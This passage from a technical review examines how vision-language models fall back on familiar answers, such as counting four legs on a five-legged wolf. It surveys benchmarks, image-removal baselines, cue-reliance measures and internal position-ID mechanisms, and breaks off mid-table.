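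A model can also give the usual answer because it fails to detect a part. If it misses a dog's thin extra leg, it will count four. Pictures with a part removed are a better test of guessing, because missing a leg can't lead a model to report four legs on a three-legged dog. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. Some models may have counted a leg twice, but a failure to detect parts can't explain the higher rate for pictures with parts removed.

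### Seven kinds of altered picture

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on 1,392 images from seven domains, including the animals and grids described earlier.

| Domain | Typical change | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 273 | 2.12% |
| Logos | a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 207 | 6.13% |
| National flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25% |
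| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced at the start of a game | 144 | 26.25% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | two circles that really do differ in size | 396 | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% |

The average accuracy over the seven domains is 17.05%, or 11.4% without the illusions. The illusions raise the average because they come with yes/no questions and half of them are the classic versions, for which the well-known answer is right.

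Of all the models' answers, 75.70% were the usual answer. On the illusions, the models gave the well-known answer 78.02% of the time. When the illusions are excluded, about 85% of the errors matched the expected value, which in the grids came from the surrounding cells.

The models seem to have done worse when the altered detail was small. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos, which usually appear larger. The models also did worse on birds' thin legs than on mammals' legs. They had trouble even when the question stated the usual number. For example, they were right only 25.11% of the time when asked whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", compared with 100% on unaltered pictures. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered counting accuracy by another 2 to 6 points.

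Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds or, in the computer-drawn pictures, changed them substantially. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points. Right answers replaced only about half of the usual answers that disappeared, so the models still often miscounted when the surroundings no longer suggested a familiar subject.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then fell as they used even more. The share of usual answers kept falling, so at the longest lengths models were replacing usual answers with other mistakes. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to overthinking. Models may instead reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, which would lower accuracy at those lengths even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

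### How newer models do

CounterCount has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the usual pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The two best models in the main comparison, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were right for 64.6% and 62.1% of the altered pictures.

Models gave the usual count 73% of the time for altered insects and other bugs, but 9% of the time for altered housing. Accuracy also fell as the number of parts grew, from 69% when the right count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so limited counting ability also contributed to the errors.

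Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make models use the visual details more. Blurring everything except the counted parts and warning that some images had unrealistic counts each raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Even with the warning, average accuracy was only 53.8%.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones. In CounterCount, larger models did better in every family except Gemma 3.

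### The five-legged wolf

One model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. One gave it a finer view, with more tokens for each part of the picture. The other made it more likely to count what was visible instead of assuming the typical number. They tested the changes separately and together, and also tested four closed models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. The table gives the number of correct runs.

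| Picture | Original model | Finer view | Counting change | Both changes | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 21 |
| Bird with three legs | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 21 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 21 |
| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 21 |

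With 36 image tokens for the legs, the original model always answered that the wolf had four. With 910, it answered "five" every time. For the Audi logo, the finer view raised the number of tokens from 21 to 84, but the model still answered "four" in every run, and only the counting change helped. Both errors match the usual answer, so the share-of-errors measure would classify both as knowledge defaults, even though too little visual detail contributed to the first. Knowledge may also have contributed to that error, if the model defaulted to the usual number when it couldn't make out the legs.

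Of the closed models, only GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" for the wolf, in all three of its runs. The other 18 runs gave "four".

Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures partly because the changes corrected the model's answers, so the examples don't show how common each cause is. Their results on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark give a better idea. The original model scored 74.7%, the finer view raised this to 78.4%, and adding the counting change raised it to 91.1%. More of the gain came from changing how the model answered than from improving its view. However, Zhang and colleagues had developed the changes using other questions from the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from fitting the changes to altered pictures.

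Newer models still seem to have difficulty with altered pictures. Two recent closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 50.8% and 62.8% on the same questions. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier average of 17.05%, which covers the full set and weights its seven domains equally.

### Reasoning that begins with the usual number

The models' written reasoning often gives the usual number before any counting. In one run on the five-ring logo, the original Qwen model identified the brand as Audi, wrote that Audi has four rings, and then counted "1, 2, 3, 4". On the three-legged bird, it wrote that a rhea has two legs and then described two. With the finer view, it wrote in one run that Adidas usually has three stripes and that it would count what was visible, then again counted three. A written count therefore doesn't show that the model got the number from the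 picture.

Models can also invent visual details that support the usual answer. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a picture of a chair floating in mid-air. About 87.5% of the sampled responses placed the chair on the floor, and one described its legs as resting on the rug.

After the counting change, Qwen's reasoning about the logo cited an instruction to trust direct observation in 15 of 16 new runs at the chosen strength, although the question contained no such instruction. All 16 runs gave the right answer. But one of the seven earlier runs gave "six", and in another the model wrote that the logo seemed too wide for four rings. The model may sometimes reject the usual number first and then settle on a nearby one without counting reliably.

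### Bringing out an ability with examples

If a model can count legs but tends to rely on what it knows, a few examples might be enough to make it count. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, with questions about animals' legs and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the relative position of two objects. Without changing the model's weights, they showed it up to 32 other pictures with questions and correct answers before each question, mixing usual and altered pictures where possible.

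With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on usual ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on usual ones. Vo and colleagues had earlier found that such examples didn't help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier test used too few examples, with too little variety in the answers.

With the examples, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on altered pictures rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, and its overall counting accuracy also rose. A model that had only learned to avoid the usual answer, much as some training methods exploited the reversed answer frequencies in VQA-CP, would have done much worse. The leg-counting task had five possible answers, so always avoiding the usual count and guessing among the other four would give about 25% accuracy on altered pictures and 0% on usual ones. However, the examples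 lowered the accuracy of the two largest Qwen3-VL models on usual leg pictures by 6 to 7 points.

Examples that used a different kind of picture also helped. Qwen3-VL-32B's overall accuracy on the leg questions rose from 32.1% without examples to 43.5% after examples of counting plain shapes, and to 54.4% after examples with animals. When blank images replaced the example pictures, accuracy was only 28.4%, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gains.

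Examples helped less when an altered animal had four or five legs. In a separate test with 8 to 16 plain shapes, they didn't reliably improve counting. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples can help a model use an ability it already has but can't make a weak ability reliable.

### Correcting usual facts in text

Ling and colleagues tried to reduce knowledge defaults by training on text alone. They took facts such as "strawberries are red" and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each one without a picture, wording the question in several ways. If at least 80% of the answers gave the recorded value, they replaced that value with an unusual one, such as "pink". If fewer did, they kept the value because it already conflicted with the model's default answer. They turned the resulting facts into written scenes with questions and kept the questions the model got wrong.

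In the first stage of training, the model learned from written reasoning that followed the scene description to the right answer. In the second, it learned from pairs of its own responses to the same question to prefer the one that followed the description over the one that gave the usual fact. The vision encoder and connector stayed unchanged throughout.

Average accuracy on three picture benchmarks rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of usual answers fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures and scores on general tests each changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the model hadn't merely learned to reject usual answers, which would have made it worse on ordinary pictures. Since the vision encoder hadn't changed, at least some of the original errors must have come from how the language model used the visual information.

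Many of these questions had only two options, so every error on them was the usual answer, and the usual answer's share of errors was 100% whatever the cause. On the one set with four options, that share fell from 82% before training to 76% after. Usual answers on that set fell from 37.0% to 24.7% of all answers, while other errors went from 8.3% to 8.0%, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from fewer usual answers.

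### Are the altered pictures clear?

Models might fail on an altered picture because the alteration is unclear. Image generators have their own defaults. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew four. Legs in generated images can also merge or overlap.

Wang and colleagues had two people answer the question about each altered picture without knowing the intended answer. They kept a picture only if both gave the intended answer and judged the picture clear.

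| Task | Candidate pictures | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 302 | 36.4% |
| Relative position | 208 | 38.5% |
| Direction | 158 | 50.6% |
| Colour | 135 | 88.9% |
| Shape of traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |

The objection is therefore serious for counting pictures that nobody has checked. It is weaker for the published results, because Wang and colleagues discarded the rejected pictures before testing. Vo and colleagues and Alzahrani and colleagues also checked their generated pictures by hand. Still, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark, so some of its questions may be hard to answer at a glance.

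Colour questions separate guessing from poor perception more clearly than counting questions do. Qwen3-VL-32B named the colour correctly in 70.0% of the altered animal pictures, and in 96.7% after 16 examples showing other animals. Those examples would not have fixed most of the errors if the colours had been hard to see.

Unedited photographs can mislead models too. In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) collected 904 misleading real photographs, such as one of a mug of milk that seems upside down. Closed models averaged 61.59% accuracy on open-ended questions about them. Unusual viewpoints and unclear boundaries also contributed to the errors, and the accuracy scores don't show how many came from models relying on prior knowledge.

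### A purple lemon

Knowledge about one object can also affect a model's answer about another. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) gave an early example with the caption-scoring model CLIP. When a picture contained a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP tended to choose "purple" as the lemon's colour, even though the lemon was visibly yellow and the usual answer would have been correct.

CLIP seems to have treated the picture as a collection of concepts and chosen the colour by association, not location. The caption already mentioned the lemon, and "purple" matched the remaining object, the eggplant. This looks like a binding error, since CLIP gave the lemon the eggplant's colour, but the picture alone can't show whether CLIP used the visible purple or a learned association between eggplants and purple. Painting the eggplant green would help to distinguish the two, because an answer of "purple" would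 suggest the learned association, while "green" would suggest that CLIP mixed up the visible colours.

### Why this doesn't work for plain cubes and spheres

A cube has no usual colour, so changing a red cube to blue produces another ordinary scene, and a wrong answer of "red" doesn't match any fact about cubes. Researchers can create an expectation through training, as in the CLEVR test with separate colour palettes for cubes and cylinders, but that measures a frequency default. They can also create an expectation within the picture, as Vo and colleagues did with their grids.

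Wang and colleagues included a version of each task with plain shapes. Qwen3-VL-32B, without examples, scored as follows:

| Task | Plain shapes | Familiar subjects, usual and altered |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.0% | 80.8% |
| Shape | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Counting | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| Direction | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Relative position | 80.8% | 69.2% |

With plain shapes, where no familiar subject suggested an answer, the model named every colour and shape correctly but got about a fifth of the questions about relative position wrong. Those errors could come from misperception, a preference for one of the options or some other default, and the questions have no usual answer that would help tell these causes apart.

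Most questions about altered pictures also concern a single prominent object. A model can correctly count the legs of a five-legged wolf without having to pick it out from other wolves by size, colour and position. Even a perfect score on such pictures would therefore not show whether the model checks every constraint in a phrase like "the small red metal thing left of the large blue cube".

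## Removing or changing the image to measure reliance on defaults

Altering the picture works best with familiar subjects, because the answer expected from common knowledge is then wrong. Removing the picture works for any subject, including plain blocks. Without the picture, a model's answers must come from the question, the answer options or the model's own preferences. It is harder to tell how many of its answers with the picture come from those same sources.

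### Three models without pictures

BedBench, a 2026 benchmark, has thirteen tasks about computer-drawn objects, most of which consist of 10 to 15 connected blocks shown from two opposite sides. The earlier comparison between models' colour counts and their answers about the most common colours comes from these tasks. Thirty volunteers, who each answered one question per task, averaged 70.0%. The best of sixteen models averaged 51.5%, and always giving each task's most frequent answer would average 36.7%.

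Three open-weight models also answered BedBench's questions without the images. On most tasks, each model gave the same answer to every question. In a task about whether blocks of one colour are connected, where the possible answers are 0 and 1, all three always answered 0. When asked how many floors of an object are visible, they always answered 3.

| Task | Model | Answer without images | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
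|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected colours | all three | 0 | 51% | 53.0–61.4% |
| Visible floors | all three | 3 | 43% | 61.0–71.8% |
| Is any column too tall? | Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Is any column too tall? | Gemma4-31B | 1 | 23% | 83.0% |
| Is any column too tall? | GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1 | 23% | 78.0% |
| Number of blocks | Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 0% | 39.8% |
| Number of blocks | Gemma4-31B | 0 | 0% | 35.0% |
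| Number of blocks | GLM-4.6V-Flash | 10 | 34% | 22.2% |

The drop in accuracy when the images are removed depends both on how much a model uses them and on how often its default answer happens to be right. In the column task, accuracy fell by 12.6 points for Qwen and 55.0 for GLM. Without the images, Qwen's fixed answer happened to be the common one and GLM's the rare one. With them, GLM scored only one point above the best-constant baseline of 77%, so its large drop doesn't show that it relies heavily on the images. When counting blocks, GLM did better without images because its default answer, "10", was right more often than the counts it gave with them.

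The two scores together do limit how often a model could have used its fixed answer when it had the images. Suppose it gives that answer on a random share s of the questions and gets all the others right. If the fixed answer is right with probability b, then

accuracy = (1 − s) + s × b

Qwen scored 71.8% on visible floors, where b is 43%, so s is about 49%. Any mistakes on the other questions would make s smaller, so Qwen used "3" as a default on at most about half the questions. The same calculation for GLM's 53.0% on connected colours gives an s of 96%, so GLM could have reached that score while hardly ever looking at the image.

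The position of an option can also serve as a default. BedBench includes a multiple-choice version of its block-counting task that lists five numbers in order of size, with the right one always third. With images, the twelve open-weight models were on average 39.0 points more accurate on this version than when they had to supply the number themselves. Without images, Gemma picked the third option every time and scored 100%. It scored only 78.0% with images, so seeing the blocks sometimes led it away from the third option. In BedBench's regular multiple-choice tasks, the right option changes position, and always picking the same position scores at most 37.3% with three options and 51.0% with two.

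Reasoning before answering made the models less likely to give a fixed answer when they had no images. Their average score rose from 41.0% to 51.4% on the column task but fell from 43.0% to 32.0% on visible floors, and from 80.9% to 55.3% on the multiple-choice version of block counting. Reasoning couldn't supply the missing visual information, so the scores rose or fell depending on how often the fixed answer had happened to be correct.

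### How the answer format affects a blind score

Models that don't give one fixed answer can also score well without images. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models on 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, with four multiple-choice questions about each. The first question tests recognition of something in the diagram, and the others test relations, outside knowledge and conclusions. The researchers also redrew each diagram as a plain graph of its main facts, and used these materials to estimate the effect of three shortcuts.

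| Shortcut | How they measured it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the diagram from training | Compare accuracy on the original and on the plain graph | about 2% |
| Recalling facts about the subject | Compare the recognition questions with the other three kinds | about 5% |
| Guessing from the wording | Replace the diagram with a blank image in the recognition questions, where random guessing scores 25% | about 15% |

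The third measurement is the most direct, and its result is surprising because Chi and colleagues had already discarded diagrams if a Gemini model could answer the recognition question twice without seeing them. One question was which colour stood for the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, Llama 3.2 90B reasoned that the channel would probably have a distinctive colour and correctly chose teal.

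The other two estimates have plausible alternative explanations. Models averaged 80.6% on recognition and between 85.7% and 87.7% on the other kinds of question. This gap could mean that they recalled facts instead of reading the diagram, or that finding one small label is harder than describing a general trend. Models may also do slightly better on the original diagrams because these contain useful details that the plain graphs leave out.

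Blind scores are much lower when models have to supply their own answers. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images with existing questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It rewrote the original question for the first, built two others from simpler questions about visual details, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. Without images, six open-weight models answered between 1% and 9% of the questions correctly. Even on the original questions, they scored 5% to 9%, compared with 40% to 69% with the images.

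Singla and colleagues conclude that the text alone isn't enough to answer these questions. The models may still have guessed every time, since a guess is rarely right on an open-ended question, whereas a guess among four options is right by chance about a quarter of the time. A low blind score therefore means that few correct answers are lucky defaults, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers are defaults.

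The study's main comparison kept each image fixed and varied the question. Every model did worse on the new questions, especially those that Gemini had written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on these, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to phrasing that gives away less of the answer.

However, the new questions also ask for different things and are harder. Claude rated the difficulty of the original questions at 2.50 out of 5 and the image-only questions at 4.07. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the image-only questions. A model could make full use of the image and still score lower on these questions than on the originals.

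For the new questions that were built from simpler ones, showing a model those simpler questions with their correct answers raised accuracy by about 18 points. This suggests that the questions are answerable, but the examples also give the model facts about the picture, so the gain could come from better reasoning or from having to extract less from the picture.

### Colour counts that the models fail to use

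Guessing almost never works in one BedBench task, because the model must give the number of blocks of each of twelve colours in an object and get all twelve numbers right. People scored 93.3% and the best model scored 7.2%. Without images, all three models scored zero.

Most of the errors don't look like frequency defaults. A colour that appears in an object covers 1.48 blocks on average, so "1" is a good guess. Always answering with each colour's average count, rounded to a whole number, would be right for 61.5% of the colours present, but Qwen3.5-27B was right for only 48.2%. The twelve open-weight models gave too high a number for 52.7% of the colours present and too low a number for 14.8%. They may have counted some blocks twice, once in each view, but BedBench didn't test this.

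Showing each block as a separate flat tile helped much more than simplifying the question. Qwen got all twelve counts right for 52.4% of the objects with tiles, compared with 3.0% with the original views. Most of the remaining errors with tiles came from confusing gold with yellow. Treating these as one colour would raise the score to 89.8% for tiles but only 6.0% for the original views. Qwen could therefore keep track of twelve counts, but not when it had to combine two views of a solid object.

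Asking about one colour at a time hardly changed accuracy on the colours present, which averaged 33.2%, compared with 32.5% when the models listed all the counts together. But it raised the share of absent colours for which the models reported blocks from 22.0% to 50.3%. A question about red blocks may suggest that there are some, just as "What shape is the small red metal thing?" suggests that there is one.

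The designers then tested whether the counts were available inside the model. They trained a probe, a small network that predicts the counts from the image tokens the connector passes to Qwen's language model, without changing Qwen itself. After training on 800 other objects, the probe got all twelve counts right for 65.0% of the test objects, compared with Qwen's 3.0%. Since most of the needed information had reached the language model, a failure of the vision encoder can't explain most of the errors.

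This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on this exact task, while Qwen was not. With only 200 training objects, the probe scored 28.0%. The counts may also be present in a form that the language model hasn't learned to use. To test this, the designers trained Qwen's language model on the same 800 objects and left the vision encoder and connector unchanged. Its score rose to 68.6%, close to the probe's.

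Even then, Qwen often failed to use the colour information it could extract from the pictures. When asked which colours were most common, it was right for 35.0% of the objects when it saw the pictures and 74.2% when it received its own colour counts as text instead. On objects where it had counted every colour correctly, it scored 40.8% from the pictures and 99.4% from its counts. It could easily find the largest number in a list, but it didn't reliably produce or use such a list when answering from the pictures.

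Qwen's answers about the most common colours matched its own counts for 23.8% of the objects before this training and 36.8% afterwards. Four closed models averaged 39.0%. A model's judgement of what is most common in a scene can therefore depend on how the question is worded. Researchers looking for scene-majority defaults should work out the true majority and also ask the model which value is most common.

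### Is a missing image a fair test?

Removing the image can miss a default that a model would use with a normal picture, because the model may be reacting to the missing image. Qwen and Gemma answered that there were zero blocks, which is reasonable when nothing is visible but an unlikely default for a picture of ten or more blocks. GLM's answer of "10" is a more plausible default for such a picture. Blank images have the same problem, as seen in the earlier "0" answers to counting questions.

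Removing the image can also overstate how much a model relies on defaults, because a model that guesses without an image may still use one when it is provided. On visible floors, all three models scored at least 18 points higher with images, so they must have used some visual information.

Comparing individual answers would provide better evidence than comparing scores. If a model still gives its default answer when shown the image, its wrong answers should match its no-image answers unusually often. On the floor-counting task, researchers could check whether "3" appears among the wrong answers more often than ordinary counting errors would explain. The published BedBench results don't include this comparison.

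### Changing one cue in a normal picture

Editing a small part of an image can test for defaults without removing the whole image. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) studied questions about photographs, such as "Is there a mouse?" A desk with a keyboard and a monitor suggests that there is also a mouse, so a model might answer "yes" from that context alone. Mohammad and Younis call such a feature of the image a cue, and they measure a model's reliance on it in four steps.

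1. Choose a photograph that contains the object and other things that often appear with it.
2. Erase the object, fill the gap with background, and leave the other things in place.
3. Ask whether the object is there. The right answer is now "no".
4. Ask about an unrelated object that is also absent, such as a giraffe, in the same edited picture.

Reliance is the error rate in step 3 minus the error rate in step 4. If a model wrongly says "yes" 30% of the time when asked about the mouse and 5% of the time when asked about the giraffe, its reliance on the scene is 25 percentage points. Both questions use the same edited picture, so the subtraction removes the model's general tendency to say "yes" and much of the effect of the editing. In a check on two models, edits that should have made no difference changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

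Mohammad and Younis use reliance to predict how a model will do on a new set of pictures:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

The predicted error is the model's ordinary error plus, for each cue, its reliance on that cue multiplied by the share of questions on which the cue misleads. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 4% and relies on the scene by 25 percentage points, while model B has 8% and 5 points. If the scene never misleads, A is better. If it misleads on 80% of the questions, the predicted errors are 24% for A and 12% for B. The two models have the same predicted error when the scene misleads on 20% of the questions.

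They tested whether reliance on defaults predicts which models fail on existing benchmarks, and compared it with plain answer bias, or how readily a model says "yes" when asked about unrelated objects that aren't in the image. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the measure ranks the models in the same order as their failures do.

| Failure | Models | Reliance | Answer bias |
|---|---|---|---|
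| Wrong "yes" about objects the scene suggests, in unedited COCO photographs | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Extra wrong "yes" answers caused by a sticker naming an absent object | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Wrong "yes" on DASH-B, a set of misleading web images | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

For the stickers, the researchers measured reliance by pasting words onto photographs. That measure did even better on nine models they hadn't used to design the method, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.55 for answer bias.

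On DASH-B, answer bias predicted failures better than reliance did. Across the same nine models, its correlation with failures was 0.98, compared with 0.80 for reliance, and reliance added almost nothing once answer bias was accounted for. One possible reason is that DASH-B's images were chosen because models made mistakes on them, so the misleading detail could be anything, not just something that usually appears with the object. A model that readily answers "yes" would do badly whatever the detail was.

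The predictions also helped choose between models. On new images from two collections, where 80% of the questions were misleading, picking the model with the lowest predicted error gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for picking the one with the lowest ordinary error. On new COCO images, the researchers had predicted an improvement, but the two methods were about equal, at 6.4% and 6.6%, because nearly all the models could answer those questions and there was little error to avoid.

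These tests cover only whether an object is present. A model that isn't misled about a missing mouse might still ignore a colour or a position when it has to choose between similar objects.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and recording how its answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 18 models, asking each model every question six times. The 544 questions are easy for people, and over half include an image. They form 136 families of four closely related versions.

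If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from the c correct ones. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83%, but its chance of four correct tries is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this chance over the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

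The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. On average, they got every repeat of every version right in 85.8% of question families. If each try were independent and right 97% of the time, all 16 tries would be right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions.

Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions where its answers varied. A model that gets a question wrong every time might be repeating a default or misreading the picture in the same way. Varied answers might come from guessing or from uncertain perception.

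The researchers used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception. It classified 8% as cases where the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail, which resembles a knowledge default. These shares are approximate, partly because a judge can't always tell a miscount from a guess that gives the same number.

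Repeating a question can't detect a default that happens to be right, because the model will be right every time. A test can expose the default only by changing the correct answer, as happens when the shapes rotate in the ten-object scene.

The B-score, which Vo, Taesiri and colleagues proposed in 2025 for language models, uses repetition in another way. It compares answers from separate conversations with answers from a single conversation in which the model can see what it answered before. For an answer a,

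B(a) = P(a | separate conversations) − P(a | one conversation)

In the B-score experiments, models asked for a random choice often favoured one answer, but spread their answers more evenly when they could see their earlier ones. This difference gives the favoured answer a positive B-score. The score also helped to decide which answers to factual questions to accept.

For the question about the small red metal thing, suppose a model answers "cube" in 80% of separate conversations but only 40% of the time when asked repeatedly within one conversation. The B-score of "cube" is 0.4, which suggests a preference that the model gives up easily. But repeating the question may also imply that the previous answer was wrong, so a model might abandon a correct answer too. Before treating a high score as evidence of a default, researchers would need to measure how often models abandon answers they are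 known to have checked. A default that the model gives equally often in both settings would have a score of zero.

### Estimating how often a model uses each route

Scenes with known near matches and a known majority make it possible to estimate how often a model checks the constraints, drops one or names the majority. Suppose a model sees 600 different scenes like the ten-object one, 200 for each of the three arrangements of shapes. Each time, the question is "What shape is the small red metal thing left of the large blue thing?" The following counts are invented:

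| Answer | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the target | 420 | 70% |
| Shape of the near matches | 60 | 10% |
| Majority shape | 120 | 20% |

The simplest estimate assumes that, for each answer, the model checks every constraint and is right, drops one constraint, or names the majority shape. If it drops one constraint, the target and one near match remain, and it is equally likely to choose either.

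Let c, d and m be the shares of answers that come from checking, dropping a constraint and naming the majority. Then

- target: c + d/2 = 70%
- near match: d/2 = 10%
- majority: m = 20%

The second line gives d = 20%, and substituting that into the first gives c = 60%. The model therefore checked 360 questions, dropped a constraint on 120 and named the majority on 120. Of its 420 correct answers, 60 (one in seven) were lucky.

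The share of checked answers, c, is the target share minus the near-match share. This holds even if the model sometimes picks a shape at random or always gives the same word, because in a balanced set of scenes these habits add equally to both shares. With 600 independent answers, the margin of error for c is about 5 percentage points. Repeating the question on a few scenes wouldn't give the same precision, because the answers would not be independent.

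Other assumptions matter more. The table shows how the estimates change while the counts stay the same.

| Assumption | Checked | Dropped constraint | Majority default | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice between target and one near match | 60% | 20% | 20% | none |
| Model prefers the target two to one | 50% | 30% | 20% | none |
| Model drops two constraints and picks evenly among three objects | 65% | 15% | 20% | none |
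| Even choice, but 10% of answers are always the same word | 60% | 13% | 17% | 10% constant answers |
| Even choice, but half the near-match answers are binding errors | 65% | 10% | 20% | 5% binding errors |

Researchers could test whether the model chooses evenly between objects that fit the description by leaving a word out of the question. Without "metal", the description fits both the target and the red rubber near match. If the model has no preference between them, it should name their shapes about equally often. Removing "small", "red" or the position would also test the other near matches. Researchers could use scenes with only one kind of near match to find out which constraint the model drops and whether it drops more than one.

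Constant answers would make accuracy differ between the three arrangements. If the model answered "cube" on 10% of questions regardless of the target, accuracy would be about 77% where the target is a cube and 67% elsewhere. To look for binding errors, researchers could ask the model to list the objects in a separate conversation and check whether any listed object combines features of two real ones. Questions about the target on its own would show how often the model misreads its shape.

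The majority estimate also assumes that the model can tell which shape is most common. In the ten-object scene, the majority shape leads by only five to four. A model could default to the near-match shape after mistaking it for the majority, and the estimate would count that answer as a dropped constraint. Adding more objects of the majority shape would reduce this problem.

Editing the background would test the majority default. When the target is a cylinder and most objects are cubes, researchers could turn the four gray cubes into cylinders. This would make cylinders the most common shape without changing the target, the near matches or the question. If the estimate is right, the 20% of answers that named the majority shape will become correct by luck, and accuracy will rise from 70% to 90%. As a control, researchers could paint the gray cubes brown instead, which should leave accuracy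 at 70%. If the model still answers "cube" just as often after the cubes become cylinders, those answers weren't majority defaults.

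## Evidence from attention, internal features and confidence

A model can give the same wrong answer whether it mixed up two objects or never searched for the right one. Researchers who have the model's weights can look inside it for signs of which happened. A language model processes tokens in a series of layers, and each layer updates every token's state, which is a list of numbers.

Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from other tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head assigns weights that show how much a token draws on each part of the picture. A probe, like the one that predicted colour counts earlier, is trained to predict a fact from a model's internal state. Unlike attention weights and probes, causal mediation tests whether the information affects the answer. Researchers copy an internal state from one run into another and check whether the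 answer changes.

### Finding an object by its position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B tracks which features belong to which object. The model received an image of several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that described all but one of them, and it had to describe the remaining shape.

With six objects, the states at the end of the caption grouped by the missing object's position in layers 19 and 20, then by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. The model seems to locate the object first and then use its position to retrieve its features. Assouel and colleagues call the internal marker for a position a position ID.

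The researchers tested this with pictures of two objects. In the first picture, a red square is on the left and a blue circle is on the right. The caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a", so the next word should be "blue". In the second picture, the objects are swapped, so the circle, which the caption has yet to name, is on the left. The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads from the model's run on the second picture into its run on the first. If a head carries the position of the object to be named next, the model should now use the object on the left and output "red", even though the caption has already mentioned the red square. The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21.

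To find the heads that look up features, the researchers kept the position and changed the object, for example from a blue circle to a green triangle. Copying those heads' output should change the answer to "green". These heads were mainly in layers 21 to 27. In both tests, the measure was

effect = (score of new answer − score of original answer) after copying − (the same difference) before copying

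If the raw score of "red" trails that of "blue" by 4 before copying and leads by 1 afterwards, the effect is 5.

Another experiment changed the position IDs directly. The model received an image of four objects in a two-by-two grid and had to name the colour of one shape. Each image token has a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how much attention the token receives. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position IDs of two objects without changing the picture. In layers 21 to 28, the swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model name the other object's colour. It was much less effective in earlier layers.

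### When position IDs fail

Assouel and colleagues then compared grids of distinct objects with grids whose objects shared a few colours and shapes. Position IDs were weaker when objects shared features. To test whether this caused the errors, they replaced the layer 18 state at the end of the caption with an average state from grids of distinct objects where the missing object was in the same position.

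| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, state replaced |
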